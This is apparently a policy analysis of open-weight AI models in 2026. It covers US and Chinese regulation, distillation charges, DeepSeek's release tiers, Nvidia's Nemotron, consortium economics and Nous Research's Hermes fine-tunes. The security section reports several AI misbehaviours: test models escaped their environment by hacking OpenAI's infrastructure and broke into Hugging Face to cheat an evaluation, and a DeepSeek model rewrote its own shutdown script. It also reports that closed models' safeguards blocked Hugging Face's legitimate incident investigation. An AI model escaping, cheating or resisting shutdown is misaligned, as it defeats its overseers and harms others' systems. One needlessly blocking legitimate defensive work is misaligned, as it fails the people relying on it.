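American officials had tried to restrict Chinese open models before. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department circulated draft rules in summer 2025. Another proposal would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who didn't want regulation to stifle innovation killed both. In June 2026 a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the administration held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

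A week after Kimi K3's launch, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) interprets the two statements as a coordinated signal. A White House official also said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disputed this (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that officials discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers.

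If the distillation charge is right, K3 owes part of its quality to closed models, and better defences at the American laboratories would slow the Chinese ones. Uren doubts that distillation explains much. He cites Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who wrote that it can't account for K3's performance, and Lambert, who thinks it is becoming less important in training generally. Ball doesn't favour open weights, which makes his opinion somewhat more credible here. Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic has since made distillation harder, partly by stopping users from editing a conversation's history. The next few Chinese releases may show how much these restrictions matter.

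OpenAI and Anthropic both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. OpenAI said it supported open models within a national framework but did not explain how that would work. Both companies sell closed models and would gain from restrictions on open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warned of regulatory capture, meaning that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

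The companies did not agree on a ban, however. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) on 23 July that he did not support one. OpenAI also signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July with more than 200 signatories. Nvidia, which sells chips to many of the companies that run open models, signed it too, as did Meta, Google, Amazon and Hugging Face, but Anthropic did not.

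The signatories argue that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without training one from scratch and avoid being locked into a single supplier. They ask the government to expand access to computing, invest in shared datasets and avoid premature restrictions. They concede that modified versions of a released model are hard to trace or reverse. The letter does not mention China, and a company could sign it in good faith and still support blacklisting Moonshot. It is therefore better evidence of support for American open models than for continued access to Chinese ones.

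After the industry's protests, the administration turned to making American models more competitive, The Decoder reports. In early August, officials presented a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, but exempted open-weight ones. They told companies they might extend the framework to open-weight models later, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. By mid-October, Zhou found, the government had not put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation.

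### Procurement and chips

Without a ban, Washington turned to narrower measures. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open models. The Record describes it in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs' examples are Airbnb, DoorDash (which had signed the July letter) and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. They warn that removing the Chinese models later would take years, which suggests that switching to another parent model is slower for a large company than the price of a fine-tuning run implies.

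A rule that took effect on 19 November may affect the supply of new models more, although it doesn't mention weights. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had used such data centres abroad to access Nvidia chips they could not import. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely.

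Suppose that Moonshot were the only developer releasing open-weight models, that closed developers progressed steadily, and that each Moonshot model trailed the best closed one by four months at release. If Moonshot released a model every six months, fine-tuners would work with one that was four to ten months behind, or seven on average. If it released one every twelve months, the gap would be four to sixteen months, or ten on average. The real effect of slower releases could be smaller, because other developers publish between Moonshot's releases. It could also be larger, because a laboratory with fewer chips may produce weaker models as well as later ones, and because the same rule applies to all of Moonshot's Chinese competitors.

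### Beijing's support for openness and its new controls

On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a promise that releases would continue. Webster (2026) disagrees in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noting that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and that Xi ended by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. Webster also traces the phrase about open source to a 2017 national plan, which predates current language models. He thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

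China's Commerce Ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export controls on closed and open models, according to a Reuters report cited by FDD (2026), a policy brief from an American think tank. The controls discussed included simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones. Yet the leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. That may have changed by the autumn.

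On 16 October China's ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export the country bans or restricts. Consultation closed on 15 November, but companies have had to register some transfers since the day of the proposal, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. Access to a model through an app, a website or a programming interface does not count as an export. The controls do not cover technology that is already public.

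*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (*The Next Web*, 2026) summarises further details from a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The draft would ban the export of large models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data". Its thresholds for large models are training compute above 10²⁶ operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a capability ranking in the world's top ten.

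Kimi K3 and Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 are both above 2 trillion parameters. The compute threshold is much harder to reach. Qwen3.8 uses 95 billion parameters for each token, so by the formula used earlier its training data would have to amount to

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 175 trillion tokens

or about 32 times what the larger Olmo 3 used. The ranking threshold matters most in the long run, because it rises as models improve. A Chinese model strong enough to win users from the best closed ones would probably be in the top ten.

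Open-source technology is supposed to get an automatic licence, which the CCTV-affiliated account calls "immediate reporting and export". It names DeepSeek and MiniMax as the first two companies to register and obtain the right to release openly. If the system works as described, a Chinese developer can still publish its weights with little delay. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the automatic licence covers models above the thresholds, or how another part of the draft would apply to coding models. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports a proposed ban on exporting tools that generate malicious code and a restriction on those that find vulnerabilities. Any strong programming model can do both to some extent. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was nevertheless available for download while the draft was pending.

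Even an automatic licence gives the government a way to stop releases, because once every developer has to register before publishing, officials can stop granting licences automatically. Webster thinks Beijing could always have stopped releases somehow, so the draft may increase its readiness to use that power more than the power itself.

DeepSeek has gone further than the government by adopting its own release rules. In a policy published on 3 December, the company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but separated approval to release a model for download from approval to offer it on its hosted service. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the policy grades a model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

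- L1 means weaker than the strongest open model in that area. DeepSeek can publish the weights under its ordinary procedure.
- L2 means at least as strong as the best open model but below the leading closed ones. The company must reduce the risks, test the model without its external safeguards, and get approval from an ethics committee.
- L3 means level with the leading closed models or better. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if its analysis shows a documented margin below critical danger thresholds.

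Under this scheme, how easily DeepSeek can release a model depends on what others have released. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a hacking test, the best closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek's new model scores 65. DeepSeek's model is then L2, and extra conditions apply to its release. If Moonshot publishes a model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and the conditions no longer apply. But if Moonshot and the others stop publishing, the standard stays at 60 and all of DeepSeek's stronger models face the extra conditions. If one company stopped publishing, others would therefore be more likely to hold back too. The policy relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, so outsiders can't predict which models will pass.

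### What the security case rests on

Advocates of restriction can point to an incident from the same month as K3. OpenAI was testing several models, including an unreleased one, with their safeguards switched off. The models hacked OpenAI's infrastructure to escape the test environment, then broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. Uren, who recounts the incident, notes that Britain's AI Security Institute had just estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. On that estimate, anyone will soon be able to download a model capable of such an attack and remove its safeguards, and its developer will have no way to cut off their access.

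The filters on a hosted service make a measurable difference, but people who download the model don't get them. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* cites a Concordia AI test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's filters and 12% with them.

The Hugging Face incident also supplies the best argument against restricting open weights. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with leading closed models, their safeguards blocked the work because the evidence it had to submit looked like an attack. It instead ran Z.ai's open GLM 5.2 on its own hardware, went through more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what would usually take days. The attack had come from a closed developer's models, so restricting open weights would not have prevented it and could have left Hugging Face without the tool it used to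 respond.

If one country restricts the weights, honest companies there will comply, but attackers in other countries will also still have them. Defenders with early access to closed models can look for vulnerabilities in the months before open models catch up. Uren's newsletter reports that the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days, probably found with AI tools, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have given selected security firms access to their strongest systems to do this work. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that US rules penalising open models would let other countries take the lead in them.

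The July dispute was mostly about what open models would soon be able to do, and there was much less evidence of harm already done with them. A joint American and British government analysis had found the offensive cyber abilities of recent top Chinese models significantly behind, and Webster infers that Beijing had not yet seen a risk it considered unacceptable. The lack of documented attacks offers limited reassurance, because developers have no logs from people who run their models privately. Opinion may have been shifting by late autumn. At the end of October, after a run of critical software flaws that became known as "Black October", Lambert published a post titled *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* It isn't clear from the disclosures alone whether open models helped anyone find or exploit those flaws.

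On this evidence, the case for testing each new model before its weights are released is fairly strong, because a release can't be undone. There is only a weak case for banning models that are already public, since attackers would keep their copies and the ban would mainly affect people who obey the law.

### What each instrument would leave to fine-tuners

The measures under discussion differ considerably in how they affect retraining. In the table, the United States applies the ban, procurement bar and chip rule to Chinese models, and China imposes the export control.

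| Instrument | Copies already downloaded | Future releases | Hosting | What fine-tuners keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | Illegal to use in the US, but hard to find | Continue, though with fewer American users | Ends at American hosts | Everything outside the US; private, illegal use inside it |
| Procurement bar | Barred from government work | Continue | Continues for other customers | Everything except government-related business |
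| Chip control | Unaffected | Come later and may be weaker | Developers have less capacity; other hosts unaffected | All existing models, with a longer wait for new ones |
| Pre-release review | Unaffected | Delayed, or limited to a hosted service | Continues if the hosted version passes | Existing models and any that pass |
| Export control on weights | Unaffected outside China | Need a licence and could stop | The developer's own service continues | Existing models, plus whatever China licenses |

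Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, judges that an American ban on downloadable weights would be nearly impossible to enforce. This is true for a hobbyist with a copy at home, but a ban would be much easier to enforce against the public services through which retrained models compete with closed ones. Retraining would therefore remain possible in the United States but lose most of its force as a check. Because Hugging Face is an American company, fine-tuners in other countries might also have to download Chinese models from somewhere else.

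The effect of a ban would depend on how it defined a Chinese model. Most large American open releases in 2026 were derived from Chinese models. If the law treated those derivatives as Chinese, a Texas company that had replaced all of a model's political positions would still have to withdraw it. The company could keep releasing its version if the law classified models only by their publisher, and the ban would then push users from the Chinese originals towards American derivatives.

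A procurement bar does far less damage to retraining. Retrainers could still serve the general public, who are most likely to want a model with different values. But some contractors would probably drop Chinese models from all their work, because running separate systems for the government and other customers costs more.

Chip controls affect only the pace of new releases, not the copies that already exist. They may also give Chinese developers more reason to publish the models they do train, if Chan is right that companies short of chips gain from letting others host their models. A laboratory that can do only one large training run a year might be more eager for people to use the result.

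Whether pre-release review would stop a model depends on what the reviewers test for. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that every model, Chinese or American, be required to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before entering the market. These tests don't cover a model's politics, so a model that passed would be as open to retraining as any other. But a serious reviewer has to assume that someone will fine-tune the safeguards away, as DeepSeek does when it tests without them. On that assumption, more models will fail as they grow more capable, however well their developers train them to refuse. The American framework can't yet keep those models off the market, because it is voluntary and exempts open weights. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who thinks the framework was never suited to Kimi K3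 or Qwen, since it relies on cooperation from developers.

An export control on weights is the most serious threat to the fine-tuning check. It would stop new downloads. Foreign customers could still use the same Chinese models through the developers' own services, but they would lose the ability to modify them. Most developers of very large open models are Chinese, so one decision by the Chinese government could cut off most of the open models large enough to compete, once retrained, with the best closed ones.

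Webster lists reasons for Beijing to avoid that decision: open models earn goodwill abroad, bring business to Chinese cloud companies, and put pressure on American rivals' prices. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests could outweigh these. A serious attack using a downloaded model might also give Washington a reason to act in the same week. Exempting American open models from the resulting rules would then be much harder.

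## Nvidia's Nemotron: open models that depend on a sponsor

If China stopped licensing exports of model weights, fine-tuners would have to rely mainly on American developers. Nvidia has perhaps the clearest reason among them to keep releasing models, because it sells the chips that people run models on. It also publishes more of the training material for its Nemotron models than Meta or OpenAI does for theirs. But Nvidia pays for Nemotron with profits from its chip business, and could stop whenever the models no longer help that business.

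### Why a company gives a model away

A company may publish a model because it sells something people need to use it. Nvidia sells chips, which every copy of an open model needs to run, so it can gain even from copies it doesn't know about. Fried (2026) notes in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* that Amazon, which rents out computers, can give a model away and still make money running it. This motive disappears if users run the model on a competitor's chips or cloud. It also weakens if other developers release enough good models, because Nvidia also sells chips to people who run Qwen.

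A free model also limits what rivals can charge for theirs. That suited Meta in 2024, when it sold no access to its own models. Once a developer starts selling access, as Meta has since done, its free models hold down its own prices too.

Winning over developers takes longer to benefit Nvidia. Bryan Catanzaro, one of three vice-presidents who lead the Nemotron work, gives an example in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, an interview recorded in January 2026. In 2006, when he was a graduate student at Berkeley, Nvidia's chief scientist visited to promote CUDA, the company's new system for programming its chips. Catanzaro rewrote some of his machine-learning code in about fifteen minutes, and it ran about 200 times faster than on an ordinary processor. Nvidia hopes that open models will attract today's students in the same way. A company could lose interest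 in attracting developers like this once they find it too hard to leave, or once they have moved to a competitor anyway.

Open releases can help with recruitment too, since some researchers want other people to see and use their work. *Building Frontier Open Intelligence*, which announced a $2 billion funding round for the American start-up Reflection AI, ends by inviting readers who share the company's mission to join. Recruitment is a reason to release models openly only while a company needs such people and can't attract them more cheaply with pay.

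### What Nvidia publishes

Nvidia has released language models since 2023, but it has not pretrained all of them itself. In October 2024 and May 2025 it released models made by post-training Meta's Llama, so it too depended on another company's releases. It has since put much more into its own pretraining. Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025, has 31.6 billion parameters, uses about 3.2 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 25 trillion tokens.

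Nvidia's *LLM Info* lists what the company publishes with the weights: datasets, training recipes, evaluation recipes and the environments in which the models practise tasks during reinforcement learning. This is most of what a fully open model requires. For Nano, Nvidia also published the pretrained checkpoint. The religious school in the earlier example could therefore start from Nano's base model and add its own examples to Nvidia's post-training data. It could do neither with gpt-oss. Lambert points out in the interview that publishing pretraining data exposes a company to legal risk and that very few companies do it.

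By the formula used earlier, Nano's pretraining took

6 × 3.2 billion × 25 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

or about two fifths of the amount for the larger Olmo 3. At the computing price that Ettinger and colleagues used, that comes to roughly $1 million. The staff cost far more. More than 500 technical employees work on Nemotron, and at an assumed $400,000 a year each they would cost $200 million a year.

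Catanzaro calls this spending "a business decision" rather than charity and gives two reasons for it. The first is that Nvidia has to decide years ahead what its chips should do well, for instance how precisely they should store numbers. Customers such as Meta know a lot about this from expensive experiments but keep most of it secret, so Nvidia trains models to find out for itself. The second is that Nvidia sells more when more people build things with AI.

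Only the second of these is a reason to publish anything, because Nvidia could learn what it needs about chip design from models it kept private. Catanzaro says Nvidia used to be "a little gun-shy" about openness and that opinion inside the company changed during 2025. Opinion could change back, and Nvidia could then stop releasing models without cutting the research.

Current market conditions give Nvidia another reason to publish its models. Martindale (2026), in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*, reports that the price of renting Nvidia's chips in Asia fell after the United States closed routes for smuggling them to China. He thinks Nvidia now wants customers to run models on their own machines, which they can do only if the weights are downloadable.

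### A coalition with one main sponsor

In March 2026 Nvidia formed the Nemotron Coalition with eight other companies: Mistral, Reflection, Thinking Machines, the search company Perplexity, the coding company Cursor, the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, the agent-tools company LangChain, and Sarvam, which works on Indian languages (Nvidia, 2026). The first project is a base model that Nvidia and Mistral develop together on Nvidia's cloud. Other members may supply data, tests and specialist knowledge for post-training. Cursor, for example, promised evaluation datasets drawn from real programming work.

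The base model is supposed to underpin the Nemotron 4 family. In August, BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) reported, citing people working on the project, that the family would include a model with one trillion parameters. On 1 December Nvidia announced that the first Nemotron 4 model, Super, would arrive in early 2027, and that cybersecurity companies had joined the coalition. Retrainers will therefore have waited at least nine months from the coalition's launch for its first model. The March announcement leaves the release and timing of everything it describes to Nvidia's "sole discretion", so the coalition's other members cannot hold Nvidia to a release or a date.

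Retrainers who need a strong model have reason to hope that Nemotron 4 is much better than its predecessor. On DeepSWE, the software-engineering benchmark, Amazon measured 3.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 77.9% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon has a competing model, but an independent leaderboard for automating office work showed a similar gap, with 3.0 for Nemotron and 73.3 for Kimi. The gap was much smaller on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, where Amazon measured 78.7 for Nemotron and 89.0 for Kimi. Nemotron 3 may be good enough for a chatbot with different political views, but not for winning programmers away from a closed model.

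### Three reasons Nvidia might pull back

In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, Lambert calls Nvidia the company best placed to support open models in the near term, then gives three ways it might retreat.

Nemotron could become good enough to compete with Nvidia's biggest customers. Judging by Amazon's figures, Nemotron 3 is far from that point, though a successful trillion-parameter model would be closer. This would be awkward for retrainers, because Nvidia would have the most reason to stop releasing Nemotron just as it became strong enough to compete with closed models.

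Nvidia could also lose the profits that pay for the work. Lambert imagines the leading AI companies being rich enough to make their own chips around 2031. Some customers have already started. Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet*, reports that Amazon did part of the post-training of its new model on its own Trainium chips, though it also boasts that it hosts the largest clusters of Nvidia chips. Under that sort of pressure, Nvidia might keep the research that improves its chips and drop the public releases.

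Lambert's last possibility is that Nvidia succeeds beyond its original aims and keeps its chips to build superintelligence itself, as a closed model. This is the most speculative of the three, but Meta went from publishing its best models to selling access to them in less than two years. Nvidia would be tempted to do the same if a model became worth more than the chips it helps to sell.

### Huang's resignation and return

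Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and its chief executive for 33 years, resigned with immediate effect on 12 November 2026, amid press allegations about his private life that raised national-security concerns. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the finance chief, Colette Kress, stepped in while the board looked for a successor. On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate him, after talking to him and to senior American officials. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that President Trump had called for this the day before. Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that officials had found no sign of lawbreaking by Huang and saw no security risk in his return.

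Huang is therefore chief executive again, after eleven days away. Nvidia is still investigating its own compliance with export controls, and Trump has asked the company to complete the investigation thoroughly.

Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30% on the news of Huang's return, according to Varghese's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Investors evidently think a good part of the company's value depends on him. But they were valuing the chip business, and his eleven-day absence was too short to show whether another chief executive would have kept Nemotron open. Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super eight days after he returned, so planning for it presumably began well before he left.

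Nemotron probably depends less on Huang than Llama did on Zuckerberg. Lambert says in the interview that Llama was built on Zuckerberg's vision "and he changed his mind". Any chief executive of Nvidia would need to know what future models will require from its chips, so the company would have reason to continue the research after Huang. The decision to publish is less secure, because a successor could reverse it and the research would still serve that purpose.

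The government's part in his return may matter as much to fine-tuners. Nvidia needs the government's permission to sell many of its chips abroad, and officials have now influenced who runs the company. If the administration wanted American companies to hold back a powerful open model, Nvidia would find it hard to refuse.

### Amazon, Thinking Machines and Reflection

Three other American companies now release open-weight models that an organisation could use instead of Nemotron. The scores below come from Amazon's own tests and include the leading Chinese model for comparison.

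| Model | Releaser | DeepSWE | Amazon's internal coding test | GDPval-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 77.9 | 58.6 | 89.0 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 74.2 | 65.4 | 86.2 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 67.3 | 51.3 | 88.4 |
| Beam | Reflection AI | 42.0 | 26.4 | 81.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 3.7 | 4.1 | 78.7 |

Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. Its licence restricts large hosting companies. Ergo scored 74.2 on DeepSWE, compared with 71.3 for Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5. On the internal test, whose tasks Amazon had kept out of its training data, Ergo scored 65.4 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3.

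Amazon can easily afford to continue. It forecasts capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, so even a $2 billion model would cost less than 1% of that. Matt Wood, Amazon's chief technologist for AI, told Fried that Ergo was the first product of a "production line" begun about eleven months earlier and that more models would follow, but he didn't promise that they would all be open. Wood also sees a gap in the market for a capable open model from a trusted American organisation, which Meta, Nvidia and the start-ups could fill. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at Forrester, told Herrera that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone".

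Amazon can also make its own cloud the best place to run Ergo. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that a faster version produces 2,200 tokens a second on Amazon's newest chips, compared with a little over 400 for the standard service. A retrainer who ran a modified Ergo elsewhere would have trouble matching that speed. The advantage makes the release more likely to pay for itself and so to continue, but it also helps Amazon against competitors that use retrained copies.

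Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning through Tinker, so an open model brings it customers directly. Its interests are therefore unusually close to those of the people who retrain its models. However, Tinker also offers Qwen and Kimi models, so the company could keep selling fine-tuning without paying to pretrain its own model, Inkling. It would need its own models most if Chinese developers stopped releasing theirs. As a start-up, it probably can't pay for large pretraining runs from Tinker's income alone, and its investors may not wait as long for a return as Amazon can.

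Reflection depends more plainly on investors, including Nvidia, the venture firms Sequoia and Lightspeed, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Beam is well behind Ergo and Inkling on both coding tests. Reflection says it has found a business model that will let it keep releasing frontier models, but its announcement doesn't explain how the business will work. If the company can't charge enough for services around a model that others can download free, its investors will have a strong reason to ask it to keep the next one closed.

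A single financial shock could affect several of these companies. Nvidia invests in Reflection and leads a coalition that includes Reflection and Thinking Machines. A fall in Nvidia's profits could therefore end Nemotron and make it harder for Reflection to raise money in the same year. Amazon is better protected from such a fall because it makes its own chips, but a general collapse in AI investment would affect all four companies.

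### Whether a consortium could replace a sponsor

Lambert argues that companies that rely on open models will eventually have to pay for them jointly. He expects plenty of smaller open models, because these complement the products companies sell, but fewer and fewer fully open models near the frontier. Relevant models are starting to cost billions of dollars to develop, and a company that gives one away forgoes what it could have earned. He thinks the Chinese start-ups Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai will feel this pressure first. A consortium would let each member pay a tenth or even a fiftieth of the cost in return for early access and some say over matters such as model size.

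Most of the saving would come from research. Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, cites work by the Allen Institute and the research group Epoch AI suggesting that about 80% of the computing behind a leading model goes on research and development, and the rest on the final training run. Chinese laboratories already avoid some duplication by publishing detailed reports that their competitors learn from. In the invented example below, a model costs $2 billion to develop, 80% of it for research, and publishing methods halves each company's research bill.

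| Arrangement for ten companies | Cost to each | Total cost | Models produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | $2 billion | $20 billion | 10 |
| Each trains its own but publishes its methods | $1.2 billion | $12 billion | 10 |
| All ten fund one model | $200 million | $2 billion | 1 |

On these numbers, building one model alone would use up Reflection's entire funding round, while paying for a tenth of a joint model would leave it $1.8 billion. But fine-tuners would have one base model to choose from instead of ten, and any bias in its pretraining data would affect everyone who used it. If Lambert is right about costs, though, most of the ten separate models would never be released, so the loss of variety may be smaller than it appears in the table.

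The plan gives companies a reason not to pay. If anybody can download the finished model, a company that contributed nothing gets the same weights as one that paid $200 million. Early access is worth money only if outsiders have to wait. A longer wait gives companies more reason to join, but it leaves other fine-tuners further behind the closed models. With fifty members, each would pay only $40 million, and any one of them could leave, expecting the other forty-nine to continue.

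One reader commented on Lambert's article that nobody had solved the questions of control and pooling intellectual property that ended earlier attempts. Another predicted that members would treat the shared model as a starting point, race to add private improvements, and hoard the most important training methods. The Nemotron Coalition fits this prediction fairly well, because most members contribute data, tests or expertise in their own products and keep building their own models.

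Private improvements would hurt fine-tuners little, though, if the consortium published its pretrained checkpoint. Members could agree on a base model and each do their own post-training, so they wouldn't have to settle what the finished assistant should say about immigration. They would still have to agree on the pretraining data, which is harder to change afterwards, and on who could delay a release.

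Lambert himself raises the objection about focus. Training a strong model means fitting chips, data and software together around one purpose, and he admits that he instinctively expects a consortium to fail because it would have to serve too many users. Nvidia struggled to keep that focus even within one company. Catanzaro recalls groups that built models and datasets separately, barely acknowledged each other's work in their papers, and multiplied the number of chips Nvidia needed. The company took some time to see that the work went better as one project, and competitors in a consortium would find it even harder to work that way.

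Staffing a consortium would also be difficult. Lambert notes high-profile departures from Qwen and the Allen Institute, and Catanzaro says Nvidia treats its employees as volunteers because they can easily change jobs. Member companies would probably want to keep their best researchers for their own products. The consortium could hire its own researchers, but it would have to compete with closed laboratories for them.

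Lambert thinks the need for open models will eventually overcome these obstacles, but need alone doesn't guarantee that, because companies can badly want a shared resource and still each wait for someone else to pay. Since he made the argument, Amazon and Meta have released strong open-weight models on their own. Neither model is fully open, so they don't contradict his prediction, but retrainers can do a great deal with the weights alone. His case for a consortium is therefore stronger for fully open models, which leave a company even less to sell.

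The Nemotron Coalition avoids most of the problems with governance and focus because Nvidia and Mistral build the base model and Nvidia decides on the release, but this makes the other members dependent on Nvidia. If Nvidia left, they would lose both the main developer and the computers. In a $2 billion project shared equally by ten companies, by contrast, the other nine could keep going after one left by raising their shares from $200 million to about $222 million each.

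## Nous Research's Hermes: what a fine-tuner can do when releases stop

If Nvidia, Amazon and the Chinese laboratories all stopped releasing weights, fine-tuners would have to work with models they had already downloaded. In August 2025, Nous Research, an American company that has retrained other developers' models since 2023, turned a Llama model more than a year old into a competitive reasoning model. But it also used newer open models to do this, and no more of those would appear if releases stopped.

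### Hermes and its parents

Nous designed its main line, Hermes, to follow the user's values more than the developer's. It calls the models "neutrally-aligned", which in practice means they refuse fewer requests and adapt more readily to the attitude a user asks for. Nous Research's web page *Hermes Agent* lists early versions built on Meta's Llama 2 and on Yi, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI. The table shows the models that later versions were built on, and also covers Arete, a separate Nous model.

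| Model | Released | Parent | Age of parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3, 70B and 405B | August 2024 | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 1 month |
| Hermes 4, 70B and 405B | August 2025 | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 13 months |
| Hermes 4, 14B | August 2025 | Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 4 months |
| Hermes 4.3, 36B | By early December 2025 | Seed-OSS (ByteDance) | over 3 months |
| Arete-27B | November 2026 | Qwen3.8 (Alibaba) | 12 weeks |

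Llama 4 had been out for four months when Hermes 4 appeared, but Nous again built the two larger versions on Llama 3.1. Each size went through about 56 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning. According to *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the 405-billion-parameter version took 71,616 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, or about $286,000 at the $4 an hour assumed earlier. At the same rate, the 70-billion version would have cost about $51,000 and the smallest about $18,000. Meta had pretrained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, roughly 270 times as many as Nous used to fine-tune each version.

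By late October 2026, Nous still listed no Hermes model newer than 4.3. It put Hermes Agent, a program that carries out tasks on the user's own server, first on its page. The parent of the latest Hermes was by then about fourteen months old, and Alibaba and others had released much stronger ones. So retrained models can become outdated simply because the retrainer has moved on to other work.

### What the retraining changed

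Nous wrote its own refusal test, RefusalBench, with 166 prompts in 32 categories of requests that leading models tend to refuse. Another model classifies each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal counts as the right answer in three categories: harm to minors, exploitation and trafficking, and suicide and self-harm.

Llama 3.1 405B scored 21.7. Hermes 4 of the same size scored 43.2 when it answered directly and 57.1 when it reasoned first, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 5.6. Nous Research's *Hermes 4.3 36B*, the page that accompanies the download, reports 74.6 for the newer model and lists Hermes 4 70B's 59.5 as the previous best. But the technical report had already given 74.3 for the 14-billion-parameter Hermes 4, so the newer model scored only 0.3 points higher.

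A model could slant every answer about immigration the same way and still do well on RefusalBench. The only evidence of wider changes in behaviour comes from Nous's informal observations. When Teknium and colleagues told several models not to flatter the user, most just dropped some polite phrases, but Hermes 4 also reasoned about how to avoid deferring. This suggests that Hermes 4 is easier to steer, but the evidence is a handful of examples chosen by its makers.

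Hermes 4 14B had the new behaviour but did worse than Alibaba's own assistant of the same size on most tests. It solved 55.4% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 77.5% for Alibaba's assistant, and scored 74.8 against 91.6 on following instructions. Nous had started from Alibaba's pretrained base model, so Hermes lacked Alibaba's reasoning training.

### Changing suppliers

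For Hermes 4.3, Nous moved from Llama to ByteDance's Seed-OSS. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes the same recipe as before, with more data and longer texts, in a run twice as large. If "twice as large" means about 112 billion tokens, the run needed about as much computing as Hermes 4 70B, or about $50,000 at the same assumed price. Nous trained the model twice, but only to compare an ordinary cluster with its own network of machines connected over the internet. Nous also kept the Llama prompt format, so applications written for the older Hermes models needed fewer changes.

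The switch went well on most tests. Hermes 4.3 came within about three points of the 70-billion-parameter model on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, with half as many parameters. It did much worse on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where the score fell from 17.9 to 6.0. Retraining seems to do little for factual recall, since Hermes 4 14B scored 5.5 and Alibaba's assistant of the same size scored 5.6.

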